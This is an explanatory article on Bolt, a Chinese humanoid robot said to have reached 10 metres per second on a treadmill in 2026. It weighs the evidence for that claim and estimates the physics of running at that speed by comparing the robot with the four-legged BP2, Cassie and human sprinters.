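# Bolt, the humanoid robot that runs at 10 metres per second

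## What was announced in February 2026

Bolt is a full-size humanoid robot with two legs, two arms and a torso. A research centre of Zhejiang University and two companies, MirrorMe Technology and Kaierda, developed the robot and unveiled it on 2 February 2026 in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It is 175 cm tall, weighs 75 kg and reached a peak speed of 10 metres per second on a treadmill. It is named after Usain Bolt, the Jamaican sprinter who holds the 100-metre world record. By 2025, China had more than 140 makers of humanoid robots and over 330 models, according to figures from the state broadcaster CCTV cited in the Hangzhou government's *China unveils world's fastest full-size humanoid robot* (2026).

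Ten metres per second is 36 km/h, or about 22 mph. Peak speed here means the highest speed reached at any moment, not the average over a distance.

The public evidence for the 10 metres per second figure is a video of a treadmill race between the red-painted robot and Wang Hongtao, the professor who heads the centre's humanoid institute. The belt speed rose from zero in steady increments, and Wang began to wobble at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), according to TVB News' *Meet "Bolt"* (2026). CGTN reported that Bolt kept a steady stride after Wang faltered, until the speed display reached 10 metres per second. In the clip that accompanies CCTV+'s *China-Humanoid Robot/Breakthrough* (2026), the robot takes shorter strides than Wang at a faster rate. If both belts were moving at the same speed, Bolt had to take more steps per second because its steps were shorter. The race means little as a contest,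 because Wang started university in 1996 and a trained runner would have lasted much longer.

The centre (HIC-ZJU, 2026) described Bolt as the first full-size humanoid to reach a peak of 10 metres per second, and said the footage runs in real time. In its launch post on X, reproduced in Stuff (2026), MirrorMe wrote "No CGI Fully Real Footage" and called Bolt the world's fastest humanoid robot. MirrorMe's claim is broader than the centre's because it is not limited to full-size humanoids.

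Both claims rest on the developers' word. CGTN's pictures are credited to MirrorMe, and none of the launch coverage mentions an outside timekeeper. The speed is a round number, which CGTN's text gives as the display's peak reading of 10 metres per second and a caption on the same page gives as "over 10 m/s". Some of the trade press then overstated how realistic the test conditions were. Electronics360's *Meet Bolt* (2026) attributed the speed to "real-world trials" outside the lab, although the race took place on treadmills and Stuff described the robot as still confined to the lab.

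### Who built it

The research centre's full name is the ZJU-Hangzhou Global Scientific and Technological Innovation Center. It opened its humanoid institute in June 2024 with backing from Zhejiang University and the Hangzhou city government (HIC-ZJU, 2024). English-language accounts translate the institute's name in several ways. In *10米/秒 全尺寸人形机器人Bolt诞生*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Jiang (2026) writes that MirrorMe and Kaierda jointly built the institute.

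MirrorMe, or Jingshi in Chinese, was founded in May 2024 by faculty and graduates of Zhejiang University. tech360.tv identified two of the founders as Wang and Jin Yongbin, a robotics researcher. The company's name refers to recognising oneself in a mirror, and its slogan adds the aim of replicating how living things move. According to a company profile (MirrorMe, 2025), Wang studied mechanics at Tsinghua University and then applied physics at Harvard. The profile also has an entry for the inventor of the team's four-legged robots, almost certainly Jin, who was born in 1995 and earned all three of his degrees at Zhejiang University. It lists his supervisor as Yang Wei, a senior figure in Chinese mechanics who also spoke at the institute's opening, though Jin is sometimes thought to be a former student of Wang's.

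In its report of the launch, the Hangzhou government called Kaierda by its full name, Hangzhou Kaierda Welding Robot Co.

Several press accounts do not distinguish clearly between the two firms. CCTV+, for example, called both "Hangzhou-based robotics startups". MirrorMe is a startup, but it is based in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026) and the address on its researchers' papers. Kaierda is in Hangzhou, but its business is welding robots.

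The partners overlap. Wang runs the institute, founded MirrorMe and appeared in the video. The team's technical paper on its four-legged robot, *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, September 2026), lists the university, the innovation centre and MirrorMe as affiliations for both Wang and Jin. A matching post from MirrorMe therefore doesn't independently confirm a statement from the centre. None of the launch announcements identifies which partner made which part of the robot, so Kaierda's share in particular is unclear.

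### From Black Panther to Bolt

The team learned to build fast robots by working on four-legged ones. Tao and colleagues list the first Black Panther's weight as 10 kg and its speed as 5 metres per second. Black Panther 2 (BP2) appeared in January 2025, and Wang told the Hangzhou government (2025) that the team had built the prototype in three months. It reached 10.4 metres per second on a treadmill, though heise online's *100 m run* noted that there was no official proof of a matching 100-metre time. MirrorMe compared the result with that of WildCat, a much heavier four-legged machine from the American company Boston Dynamics, whose 8.8 metres per second had stood as the record for a decade. By September 2026 the team had reported speeds for the 36 kg BP2 of 10.74 metres per second outdoors and 13.2 on a treadmill.

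MirrorMe had said that its next step would be a humanoid. In its 2025 profile, the company aimed to build a robot that moves better than humans within three years and to put robots into every factory and home within ten. Bolt followed about half a year later. Jiang described it as a successful transfer of the Black Panther technology to human form, which is plausible given that the same people made both. But balancing on two legs is harder than on four, and the team has not explained which parts of the older design Bolt kept.

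### The vocabulary of a running robot

A robot's leg is a chain of rigid parts that meet and turn at joints, such as the knee. The actuator is the motor, gearbox and electronics that drive one joint. It supplies torque, or turning force, measured in newton-metres. One newton-metre is roughly the turning force of a 100-gram weight at the end of a horizontal metre-long arm. BP2's motors peak at 120 newton-metres, enough to hold up about 12 kg at the end of the same arm.

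A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a robot can move, and most robots have one per powered joint. A hip that swings forwards and backwards and also sideways has two. More degrees of freedom allow more varied movement, but each extra joint adds a motor to carry and control. The number of degrees of freedom does not indicate how fast a robot can run. *Push the Limit* (2026), by another team, describes two running humanoids. The larger is 1.8 m tall, has 17 powered joints and covered 100 metres in 14 seconds. The smaller is 1.36 m tall, has 23 degrees of freedom and took 22 seconds.

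A leg is in stance while its foot is on the ground and in swing while it moves forward through the air. Walkers always have at least one foot on the ground, but running includes a flight phase, when both feet are in the air. At high speed, much of the legs' forward swing happens during flight. Cadence is the number of steps per second, counting both feet. At 10 metres per second, a runner who takes four steps a second must cover 2.5 metres with each step, while one who takes five must cover 2 metres.

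The controller is the software that reads the robot's sensors and sends commands to the actuators. BP2's main controller issues new commands 200 times a second, so at 10 metres per second the robot travels 5 cm between commands. Another, simpler layer adjusts the forces at the joints 1,000 times a second.

### What is public about Bolt, and what is not

Bolt's only published specifications are its height of 175 cm, weight of 75 kg and speed of 10 metres per second. HIC-ZJU credited "innovative joint design, high-power drive systems, and advanced whole-body control", and Jiang wrote of new joints and a thoroughly optimised power system, but neither gave figures for these features. "Whole-body control" is the most informative of these phrases. It means that the controller coordinates the arms and torso with the legs, but engineers use the term both for controllers that solve equations of motion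 as the robot runs and for trained neural networks, so it is unclear which kind Bolt has.

The launch accounts leave out:

- how many joints Bolt has, and how they are arranged
- the torque, speed and power of its motors, and their gearing
- the battery, and whether the robot ran on it during the treadmill test
- how its controller works, and how the team trained or tuned it
- how long Bolt held 10 metres per second, and how many attempts that took

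No technical paper or specification sheet on Bolt appears to have been published by early December 2026. The most likely source was the September paper by Tao and colleagues, which came out seven months after the launch, but it doesn't mention Bolt. This omission means little, because the paper is about four-legged running and its comparison table includes only four-legged robots. MirrorMe wrote its 2025 profile for the World Robot Conference, a trade fair, and a 2026 brochure or a company filing from Kaierda could well contain details that the launch left out.

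The team usually publishes more than it has about Bolt. For BP2, Tao and colleagues gave the motors' peak torque and top speed, the gear ratio, the stiffness of the leg springs and the materials of the frame. They explained that they measured the speed of the treadmill belt with a roller turned by the belt. They reported that the robot stayed above 10 metres per second for 86 seconds, while its most heavily loaded motor heated up by about 1.8 °C per second. They also listed every term of the reward used to train the controller and put the controller's code online. Other engineers could therefore check much of the work or try to repeat it.

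Some other developers of fast humanoids have published more detail. *Push the Limit* gives the joint count of its larger robot, which is close to Bolt in size, and the weights of two versions, 70 kg for most of the experiments and 60 kg for the timed sprint. It also describes the training, which started from 268 seconds of human motion capture and took about 15 hours on eight graphics cards. Bolt's claimed peak speed is well above the 7.14 metres per second that this robot averaged over 100 metres, but a peak isn't directly comparable with an average. For now, any explanation of how Bolt reaches its claimed speed has to rely on the physics of running, BP2 and better-documented humanoids.

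## What a peak of 10 metres per second on a treadmill means

Bolt reached its peak of 10 metres per second on an indoor treadmill, so the figure doesn't include a start from rest. Some trade publications wrongly reported that the run took place outdoors, which would have been harder.

### Indoors or outdoors

The investment magazine Mugglehead published the boldest version. Its article *Humanoid robot Bolt hits 10 metres per second in real-world test* (2026) reported MirrorMe as saying that Bolt reached its peak during "outdoor testing" and was the first robot of its size to do so outside controlled laboratory conditions. But the article gave no place or date for an outdoor run, and it described Bolt and Wang running on side-by-side treadmills. SVC Online's *Bolt is the world's fastest humanoid robot* also said the speed was reached "outside of lab testing", in much the same words as Electronics360.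 The similar wording suggests a common source, possibly CNEVPost, a news site about Chinese electric cars, which SVC Online credited for part of its description of the robot. If so, the agreement between these reports adds little evidence for the claim.

The evidence for an indoor treadmill is much better. It includes the video itself, and TVB News added that the treadmill was custom-made. The Hangzhou government, summarising the centre's statement, mentioned only "on-site trials" in which Wang took part. In August 2026 the team spoke about a faster run, also indoors. CCTV News' *视频丨机器人将竞逐百米“飞人”！这场比赛看点不只是速度* (2026) reported that Bolt had passed 11 metres per second in April, as a peak in laboratory testing. If the team had reached 10 metres per second outdoors, it would probably have mentioned it then.

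The confusion may come from the phrase "real-world". Roboticists often use it to mean a test on a physical robot, not a simulation. Tao and colleagues count indoor treadmill runs among their "real-world experiments" on BP2. Fox News seems to have understood the phrase this way, because its report of "real-world testing" rules out computer graphics and simulation and places the robot in a controlled testing facility. A reporter who took the phrase literally could easily have written that the run took place outdoors.

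### Why a steady treadmill obeys the same mechanics as the ground

The laws of mechanics are the same for all observers who move at constant velocity. Someone riding on the belt at a steady 10 metres per second would see the belt at rest and the robot running past at 10 metres per second. The forces between foot and belt are the same for every observer. Apart from the effect of the air, Bolt therefore has to push as hard with its feet, swing its legs as fast and produce the same joint torques on the belt as on a road.

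The backward motion of a treadmill belt does not make running easier than on a road, because a road moves backwards at the same speed relative to the runner's hips.

Running on a treadmill is exactly equivalent to running on a road only if the belt speed is constant. A landing foot slows the belt slightly, and a foot pushing off speeds it up. A powerful drive and a heavy belt keep these changes small, but a weak drive lets the belt and the runner exchange energy, which doesn't happen on a road. A springy deck under the belt also returns some of the energy of each landing. No specifications of Bolt's treadmill appear to be public, so the size of these effects is unknown.

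A robot's speed is also hard to fake on a treadmill, because a robot that runs 1 metre per second slower than the belt drifts back a metre every second and soon falls off the end. If the belt was really moving at 10 metres per second, Bolt's average speed over a few steps must have been very close to that.

### What the treadmill leaves out

The largest difference between steady running on a treadmill and on a road is air drag. A road runner pushes through the air at running speed, while a treadmill runner stays in one place in nearly still air, unless someone sets up a fan. Compared with running on a road, Bolt in effect had a tailwind of 10 metres per second.

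The drag force is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,C_dA\,v^2$$

where $\rho$ is the density of air, about 1.2 kg per cubic metre, and $v$ is the speed through the air. $C_dA$ is the drag area, which is the area that the runner presents to the wind multiplied by a coefficient for its shape. Nobody has published a drag area for Bolt. A value of 0.45 square metres is a reasonable assumption for an upright figure of adult size, and gives a force of 27 newtons at 10 metres per second. Overcoming it takes 27 × 10 = 270 watts.

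That force of 27 newtons is about 4% of Bolt's weight. Without an extra push from the legs, it would slow a 75 kg robot by 0.36 metres per second every second. The estimate isn't very sensitive to the assumed drag area, since areas of 0.35 and 0.55 square metres give 21 and 33 newtons. Wind makes a similar difference. A headwind of 2 metres per second would raise the force to 39 newtons, and a tailwind of the same speed would lower it to 17. Drag therefore matters for a robot at the limit of its motors, but it is too small to make the treadmill result meaningless.

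The effect of the ground is harder to quantify. A treadmill belt is flat, with the same grip and give at every step. Outdoors, a bump or dip makes the foot land early or late, and the controller has to correct the error within a fraction of a second. Even the BP2 team avoided most of this problem in its record attempts by using a laser to check that the ground was flat.

A robot on a treadmill has to steer enough to stay on the belt, but it never has to take a bend or follow a lane. The lanes at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing were 2.1 metres wide, according to CCTV News. A robot that started in the middle of such a lane and ran straight but 0.6 degrees off course would reach the line after 100 metres. Many teams at the 2025 Games steered their robots by remote control.

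Treadmill and overground running differ most at the start. To accelerate from rest at 2.38 metres per second squared, the rate Tao and colleagues measured for BP2 over its first 5 metres, a 75 kg robot needs an average forward force of about 180 newtons, nearly a quarter of its weight. On a treadmill, the operator raises the belt speed while the robot stays in the same place in the room. Its body does not accelerate, so the average horizontal force on it is close to zero. The legs have to move faster as the belt speeds up, but they don't have to supply the 3,750 joules of kinetic energy that a 75 kg robot has when running over ground at 10 metres per second.

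A robot on the ground also has to get rid of that energy to stop. It is as much energy as the robot would gain by falling 5 metres. Braking at 2.38 metres per second squared would take another 21 metres of track, while on a treadmill the operator slows the belt. Stopping was a problem at the Beijing Games, where several robots, including the winner of the 100 metres, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, according to OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

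### BP2 on a treadmill and on the ground

BP2 is the best available guide to how much these differences matter, because the same team tested it both on a treadmill and outdoors and described its instruments. Outdoors, it peaked at 10.74 metres per second on ordinary concrete. Tao and colleagues measured the speed with an external high-speed tracking system and checked it against a satellite receiver on the robot. The receiver used real-time kinematic positioning, in which corrections from a fixed station reduce the error to a few centimetres. Because the two instruments were independent, a fault in either would show up as a disagreement between them.

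Both instruments took ten readings a second, so BP2 travelled just over a metre between readings. This rate is high enough to establish a running speed but too low to track the small changes in speed within each step.

The roller that the team used for BP2's treadmill runs measures the belt's actual speed, whereas a treadmill's display may only show the speed the operator set. The team may well have used a roller for Bolt too, but the launch accounts don't explain where the displayed speed came from.

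BP2's treadmill peak of 13.2 metres per second is 23% above its outdoor peak. Air drag accounts for some of the gap. BP2 is 55 cm tall and 44 cm wide, so its drag area is perhaps 0.2 square metres. At 13.2 metres per second outdoors, it would face about 21 newtons of drag, or 6% of its weight. The rest of the gap could come from the surface, steering, or the length of track available to build up speed. The team may also have been more cautious outdoors, where a fall at full speed can wreck the robot. Tao and colleagues did not separate these causes.

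If Bolt lost the same proportion of its speed on leaving the treadmill as one four-legged robot did, its peak would fall from 10 metres per second to about 8.1. This is little more than a guess, because Bolt is taller and has two legs, but it is reasonable to expect some loss.

A treadmill makes endurance easier to test. BP2 spent 86 seconds above 10 metres per second, covering more than 860 metres of belt, a distance that would be difficult to arrange on a straight outdoor track. The run tested the motors' tolerance of heat as much as their strength. A 100-metre sprint at that speed takes less than 10 seconds of full effort, so BP2 had more than enough endurance for one.

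### Peak speed and the time for 100 metres

Several news outlets converted Bolt's peak speed into a race time. Gong (2026) wrote in CGTN's launch report, *Chinese humanoid robot shatters world speed record with 10 m/s sprint*, that the robot "could theoretically complete a 100-meter dash in exactly 10 seconds". Ngo (2026) repeated the calculation for the Vietnamese outlet VnExpress in *Chinese humanoid robot sets 10 m/s speed record, nearing elite sprinters*. The calculation holds only if the robot crosses the starting line at full speed. A sprinter starts from rest, so must run much faster than 10 metres per second later in the race to finish in 10 seconds.

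The cost of the start is easy to estimate. Suppose that a robot accelerates at a constant rate $a$ up to its top speed $v$ and then holds that speed to the finish. The acceleration takes $v/a$ seconds and covers $v^2/2a$ metres. With BP2's 2.38 metres per second squared and a top speed of 10 metres per second, this comes to 4.2 seconds and 21 metres. The remaining 79 metres take 7.9 seconds, for a total of 12.1 seconds and an average of about 8.3 metres per second. For any distance $D$ long enough to reach top speed, the total time is

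$$T = \frac{D}{v} + \frac{v}{2a}$$

The first term is the time the distance would take at full speed throughout, and the second is the time lost at the start.

Tao and colleagues also measured the starts of a trained sprinter and of untrained adults over the first 5 metres. Their figures show how strongly the result depends on acceleration:

| Acceleration at the start | Time for 100 m with a top speed of 10 m/s | Top speed needed for 100 m in 10 s |
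|---|---|---|
| BP2, 2.38 m/s² | 12.1 s | 14.3 m/s |
| Untrained adults, 2.8 m/s² | 11.8 s | 13.0 m/s |
| Trained sprinter, 4.8 m/s² | 11.0 s | 11.3 m/s |

These times are optimistic because they are calculated as if the robot kept up its acceleration from the first 5 metres until it reached top speed. At 2.38 metres per second squared, a robot reaches only 4.9 metres per second after 5 metres, and accelerating usually gets harder as a runner gets faster.

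BP2's results give an idea of the formula's error. For BP2's top speed of 10.74 metres per second, the formula predicts 11.6 seconds for 100 metres, but the robot took 12.2. In an earlier televised run, BP2 peaked at 9.7 metres per second and took 13.17 seconds, according to Mugglehead, while the formula predicts 12.3. Adding a similar 0.6 to 0.9 seconds to the prediction for Bolt gives around 12.7 to 13 seconds, if it starts like BP2. Bolt's acceleration is unpublished, and balancing on two legs during a hard start is a different problem, so its actual time could be noticeably shorter or longer.

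BP2 finished the test in 12.2 seconds, compared with 11.2 for the trained sprinter and 16.1 for the untrained adults. Tao and colleagues wrote that BP2 met China's Level 2 standard for athletes, but their supplement lists qualifying times of 11.74 seconds for men's Level 2 and 12.64 for men's Level 3. BP2's time meets only the Level 3 standard for men.

BP2 lost to the trained sprinter at the start. Tao and colleagues put its deficit at nearly 1 second within the first 5 metres, which is about the whole gap at the finish. (Constant acceleration at the two measured rates would produce a deficit of only 0.6 seconds, so BP2 may have been slow to start moving.) The sprinter kept gaining speed over a long stretch and then faded after about 60 to 70 metres, and the untrained adults began to slow down between 20 and 40 metres. BP2 stayed close to its top speed until the finish, since electric motors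 don't tire as muscles do. Tao and colleagues concluded that early acceleration limited BP2 over 100 metres more than peak speed or endurance did, and a treadmill test like Bolt's leaves out that part of a sprint.

The team has also confused peak speed with average speed. In August it told CCTV News that the robot got its name because its April peak of over 11 metres per second had beaten Usain Bolt's 10.44. But 10.44 is his average speed over his 100-metre world record, including the start, and his peak was above 12 metres per second. The explanation doesn't fit the dates either, because the robot was already called Bolt in February.

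### The search for a timed run

A race could have resolved much of this uncertainty. CCTV News reported in August 2026 that Bolt would enter the 100 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games, on an indoor track at Beijing's National Speed Skating Oval. By then the robot was taller and heavier than at its launch, at more than 1.8 metres and over 80 kg, so the entrant was probably a newer version. Its result would not automatically apply to the machine in the February video.

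As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published time for Bolt over any measured distance on the ground, indoors or outdoors. Xinhua's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026) named the five teams in the 100-metre final for large robots, held in Beijing on 26 August, but not the makers of their robots. Bolt may have run under one of those team names, gone out in an earlier round or withdrawn. The organisers used an electronic refereeing system, so an official time from Beijing, if one exists, would be the first speed measurement of Bolt that did not come from its developers.

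## The forces and step rates of running at 10 metres per second

Bolt has no official time, but we can still estimate how hard its feet have to push and how quickly its legs have to move at 10 metres per second. The estimates need the robot's weight, which is public, and the length and timing of its steps. The step data are not public, so values from human runners are a reasonable starting point.

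### One running step

A step begins at touchdown, when a foot lands ahead of the hips. The ground pushes the foot up and slightly backwards, which brakes the runner. The knee and ankle bend under the load, so the leg shortens and the body sinks. The leg then straightens in push-off, and the ground pushes the runner upwards and forwards. At a steady speed, the forward push offsets the braking and any air drag.

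Flight begins when the foot leaves the ground. Apart from air resistance, gravity is then the only force on the runner, and the body's centre of mass follows the same kind of arc as a thrown ball. Moving the legs can't change that arc. The leg that has just pushed off is still swinging backwards, so the hip has to stop it and bring it forward for its next landing, two steps later. The other leg lands in the meantime, so each swing includes two flight phases.

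Researchers often model a runner as a weight on a springy leg. *A simple computational method to estimate stance* divides this model's motion into a stance phase and a ballistic flight phase. BP2 has real springs in its legs, which store part of the landing energy. Whether Bolt has leg springs is not public.

Bolt's leg is probably about 0.9 metres long. The nine runners tested in *Muscular strategy shift in human running* (Dorn, Schache and Pandy, 2012) were 1.76 metres tall on average, almost the same as Bolt, and had legs of 0.93 metres. If Bolt's body also travels 0.9 metres while a foot is on the ground, a straight, rigid leg would sweep through about 60 degrees and lift the hips by 12 cm in the middle of the sweep. The leg therefore has to shorten by at least 12 cm, and by about 14 cm according to the spring formula in *Bouncing behavior of sub-four minute milers*.

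### Step length and cadence

Running speed is step length multiplied by cadence:

$$v = L_{step} \times f$$

As Dorn and colleagues' runners sped up from 3.5 to 7 metres per second, they lengthened their steps by about half, from 1.3 to 2.0 metres, and raised their cadence by a third. From 7 to 9 metres per second, their steps lengthened by only 3%, while their cadence rose by 25%, to 4.4 steps a second.

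Usain Bolt, who is 1.96 metres tall, reached high speed with unusually long steps. In his world-record race his longest step was 2.86 metres, at a cadence of 4.32 steps a second, as Štuhec, Planjšek and colleagues (2023) calculated from laser data in *Multicomponent Velocity Measurement for Linear Sprinting*. Maćkała and Mero (2013), in *A Kinematics Analysis Of Three Best 100 M Performances Ever*, put his average cadence over three races about 0.3 steps a second below that of the other finalists. They also point out that a longer step increases speed only if cadence doesn't fall by the same proportion or more.

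Nobody has published a step count for Bolt. The launch clip shows it taking shorter, quicker steps than Wang, but Wang faltered well before reaching 10 metres per second, so the comparison may not hold at full speed. For a robot that takes short, quick steps, 5.5 steps a second is a plausible guess, and would make each step 1.82 metres long at 10 metres per second. At Usain Bolt's 4.3 steps a second, the robot would need steps of 2.33 metres.

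### How hard the foot has to push

In steady running, the body has the same vertical speed at the end of a step as at the start. Over the whole step, the ground must therefore push up as much as gravity pulls down, counting both force and time. Gravity acts throughout, but the ground acts only while a foot is touching it. If $W$ is the runner's weight, $\bar F$ the average vertical force during contact, $t_c$ the contact time and $t_{step}$ the time for a whole step, then

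$$\bar F \, t_c = W \, t_{step}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\bar F}{W} = \frac{t_{step}}{t_c}$$

In both robots and people, a foot that is on the ground for half of the step has to push with an average of twice the body's weight. In *A general relationship links gait mechanics and running ground reaction forces*, Clark, Ryan and Weyand (2017) used this relationship to model the whole force curve, and the model closely matched 500 measured footfalls from 42 people running at 3.0 to 11.1 metres per second. In Tao and colleagues' calculations for BP2, the vertical ground force averaged over a full cycle stays equal to the robot's weight at every speed up to 10 metres per second, even though each contact gets shorter as the robot runs faster.

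Bolt has a mass of 75 kg, so it weighs 736 newtons. If its body travels 0.9 metres during each foot contact, the contact lasts 0.09 seconds at 10 metres per second. At 5.5 steps a second, each step lasts 0.182 seconds, and the average force on the leg during contact is about 2.0 times body weight, or 1,490 newtons. At 4.3 steps a second, each step lasts 0.233 seconds, and the force rises to about 2.6 times body weight, or 1,900 newtons. These forces are estimates, because the contact distance and both step rates are assumptions.

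The contact distance affects the force estimates about as much as the cadence does. In *‘Whip from the hip’*, Clark, Meng and Stearne filmed 40 people sprinting on the ground. The ten fastest men averaged 9.5 metres per second, and their bodies travelled 1.00 metre during each contact of 0.105 seconds. The two estimates for Bolt would fall to 1.8 and 2.3 times body weight with a contact distance of 1 metre, and rise to 2.3 and 2.9 with 0.8 metres. The fast men's timings imply an average force of 2.1 times body weight, so the lower estimate for Bolt is about what a good human sprinter produces.

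If the force rose and fell smoothly while Bolt's foot was on the ground, like half of a sine wave, its peak would be π/2 times the average, or 3.2 times body weight at 5.5 steps a second. In real landings the force rises more sharply, which Clark, Ryan and Weyand explain by treating the foot and shank, about 8% of a person's mass, as a separate weight that stops abruptly. *The biological limits to running speed are imposed from the ground up* (2010) describes treadmill tests in which sprinters' peak force was 1.74 times their average. The same ratio would put Bolt's peak at about 3.5 times body weight, but the true figure depends heavily on the weight of the robot's feet and shanks, which has not been published.

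### The trade between force and leg speed

Shorter, quicker steps reduce the force but leave less time to bring each leg forward. A leg lands on every second step, so its full cycle lasts $2/f$ seconds, and its swing lasts $2/f - t_c$. The following estimates all assume a speed of 10 metres per second and 0.9 metres of travel during contact:

| Cadence (steps/s) | Step length | Flight time per step | Average force in contact | Swing time |
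|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 2.33 m | 0.14 s | 2.6 × body weight | 0.38 s |
| 5.0 | 2.00 m | 0.11 s | 2.2 × body weight | 0.31 s |
| 5.5 | 1.82 m | 0.09 s | 2.0 × body weight | 0.27 s |
| 6.5 | 1.54 m | 0.06 s | 1.7 × body weight | 0.22 s |

Going from 4.3 to 5.5 steps a second cuts the average force by 22%. But the leg then has 27% less time to swing through the same angle, and because the acceleration needed varies with the inverse square of the time, it has to accelerate almost 90% harder. A robot with strong but slow hips would therefore do better with long steps, and one with fast but weaker legs with short ones.

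The foot has to move backwards as fast as the belt during contact, so at any cadence the leg must sweep through its 60 degrees in 0.09 seconds, or about 670 degrees per second. A robot with this leg length can't run at 10 metres per second unless its motors can turn the hip at roughly that speed.

The body rises only slightly in either case, by about 1 cm in a flight of 0.09 seconds and about 2.5 cm in one of 0.14 seconds.

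### What limits human sprinters

At top speed, fast and slow runners differ much more in how hard they push on the ground than in how fast they swing their legs. Weyand, Sternlight and colleagues (2000) showed this in *Faster top running speeds are achieved with greater ground forces*. They had 33 people run at top speeds of 6.2 to 11.1 metres per second on a level treadmill with a built-in force plate. Average force relative to body weight was 1.26 times greater for a runner at the fast end of the range than for one at the slow end. Swing time did not vary significantly with top speed.

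The same team then tilted the treadmill for five of the runners. Their top speed was 9.96 metres per second down a 6-degree slope and 7.10 up a 9-degree slope. The average force was 2.30 times body weight downhill and 1.76 uphill, while the shortest swing times differed by only 8%. Because the test compares each runner with themselves, differences in build or training can't explain the result.

Force accounts for only part of the gap between fast and slow runners, since the fastest person's speed was 1.8 times the slowest's. The force equation can be rearranged to show where the rest comes from:

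$$v = \frac{\bar F}{W} \times f \times d$$

Here $d$ is the distance the body travels during contact. A runner with 1.26 times the force still needs about 1.4 times the product of cadence and $d$. Fast runners can have a higher cadence with the same swing time because their feet spend less time on the ground.

Dorn and colleagues followed the same people through a range of speeds, while Weyand and colleagues compared different people at their limits, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Dorn and colleagues' runners got from 7 to 9 metres per second mainly by swinging their legs faster, while their peak vertical force stayed at 3.6 times body weight. The timings imply that their swing shortened from 0.43 to 0.34 seconds as they approached top speed. The fast men in *‘Whip from the hip’* took about 0.33 seconds. People seem to speed up their swing until it takes about a third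 of a second, and after that only those who can push hard enough in a short contact go faster.

The 2010 treadmill study examined why sprinters can't push harder. Seven athletes ran forwards, ran backwards and hopped on one leg, all at top speed. Their average force was 2.71 times body weight in hopping and 2.08 in forward running, so their legs could produce more force than they used in a sprint. But their foot was on the ground for 0.160 seconds in each hop and only 0.108 seconds in each running step. The study concluded that the minimum time a leg needs to apply the required force limits sprinting speed. One possible reason is how fast the muscles shorten. In Dorn and colleagues' model, the soleus, a large calf muscle, was shortening so fast at 9 metres per second that it could produce only 30% of its maximum force.

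Electric motors don't have this limit because they can build up torque much faster than muscles can, although they also lose torque at high speed. At 5.5 steps a second, Bolt would swing each leg in 0.27 seconds, faster than the sprinters. It could then reach 10 metres per second without pushing harder than they do.

### How Cassie's steps compare with a person's

The closest test of these ideas on a robot used Cassie, an Oregon State University robot with two legs and no arms or upper body. Cassie set a 100-metre record for two-legged robots in 2022. In *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running*, Crowley, Dao and colleagues (2023) trained one controller to run with many combinations of cadence and swing fraction, the share of each cycle that a foot spends in the air. They then searched in simulation for the best combinations at speeds up to 5 metres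 per second. They scored each combination on speed error, energy used per metre, average torque and average motor speed.

The researchers expected high step rates to work best at high speed, but the best gaits used long, infrequent steps with a lot of time in the air. This was true even when gaits were scored only on how closely the robot kept to its target speed. The step rate fell and then held steady between 2 and 4 metres per second. It rose again only once the swing fraction had reached its maximum, at about 4 metres per second.

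This resembles the human pattern. Crowley and colleagues compared Cassie's results with Weyand and colleagues' measurements of people, and found similar curves for step length, cadence and swing time. But while the vertical force in people kept rising almost linearly with speed, in Cassie it levelled off above about 3 metres per second. At that speed, the motors that tilt the legs sideways at the hip had reached their maximum torque.

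Cassie's use of long steps is consistent with the table above, because quicker steps reduce ground force only if each foot stays on the ground for as long as before. The table keeps the contact time at 0.09 seconds, so quicker steps shorten only the flight phase. In Cassie's older, hand-tuned gaits, the high cadence also shortened the contacts, and Crowley and colleagues blamed this for greater ground forces at the same speed.

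The result is weak evidence about what Bolt should do at 10 metres per second, because three of the four parts of Cassie's score rewarded efficiency and the comparison stopped at half of Bolt's peak speed. But the torque limit might be a reason for a robot to take short steps. Once the force can't rise any further, the robot can go faster only by raising its cadence or lengthening its contact distance, and leg length restricts the contact distance.

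### Speed relative to size

The Froude number compares runners of different sizes. It is

$$Fr = \frac{v^2}{gL}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $L$ is leg length. A body passing over its foot on a stiff leg moves in an arc, and it needs a downward acceleration of $v^2/L$ to stay on that arc. Gravity can supply no more than $g$. Above a Froude number of 1 the body would fly off the arc, so walking on stiff legs becomes impossible.

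With a leg length of 0.9 metres, Bolt has a Froude number of about 11 at 10 metres per second. Tao and colleagues gave 21.4 for BP2 at 10.74 metres per second, using its standing height of 0.55 metres in place of leg length. Standing height is a fair substitute for a four-legged robot, whose hips are near the top of its body. Using Bolt's full height would count its torso and head as leg and misleadingly lower the result to about 6.

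Bolt would have to run at 13.7 metres per second to match BP2's figure. If Usain Bolt's legs have the same proportions as those of Dorn and colleagues' runners, his Froude number at his peak of 12.3 metres per second was about 15. Relative to leg length, the robot was therefore slower than both. (Some papers use the square root of this number. Clark, Ryan and Weyand did so, and on their scale Bolt scores 3.4.)

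### Why balance gets harder

A runner needs time to correct a stumble, whether by pushing differently while a foot is on the ground or by putting the next foot in a different place. Dorn and colleagues' runners had 0.24 seconds of ground contact per step at 3.5 metres per second, while Bolt has an estimated 0.09 seconds at its peak speed. A controller that issues 200 commands a second, like BP2's, can issue about 18 during each of Bolt's contacts. Detecting the landing, working out a response and building up torque all use part of that time.

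Small timing errors also have large effects. Suppose Bolt's foot lands 0.01 seconds late, leaves the ground on time and pushes with its usual average force of 1,490 newtons. The robot loses about 15 newton-seconds of upward push, which takes 0.2 metres per second off its vertical speed at takeoff. At 5.5 steps a second, that speed should be only 0.45 metres per second, so the next flight would last little more than half as long as planned, and the other foot would have about 0.04 seconds less to get into place. Unless the controller corrects for this, that landing will be wrong too. Tao and colleagues write that small errors in contact timing, or in the robot's estimate of its own motion, can quickly build up into instability.

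Quick steps do help with balance, because a lean has less time to grow before the next landing and the robot gets more landings per second at which to correct it. Running at these speeds can also be very regular, at least on four legs. BP2's stride frequency varied by only about 0.6% during steady high-speed running.

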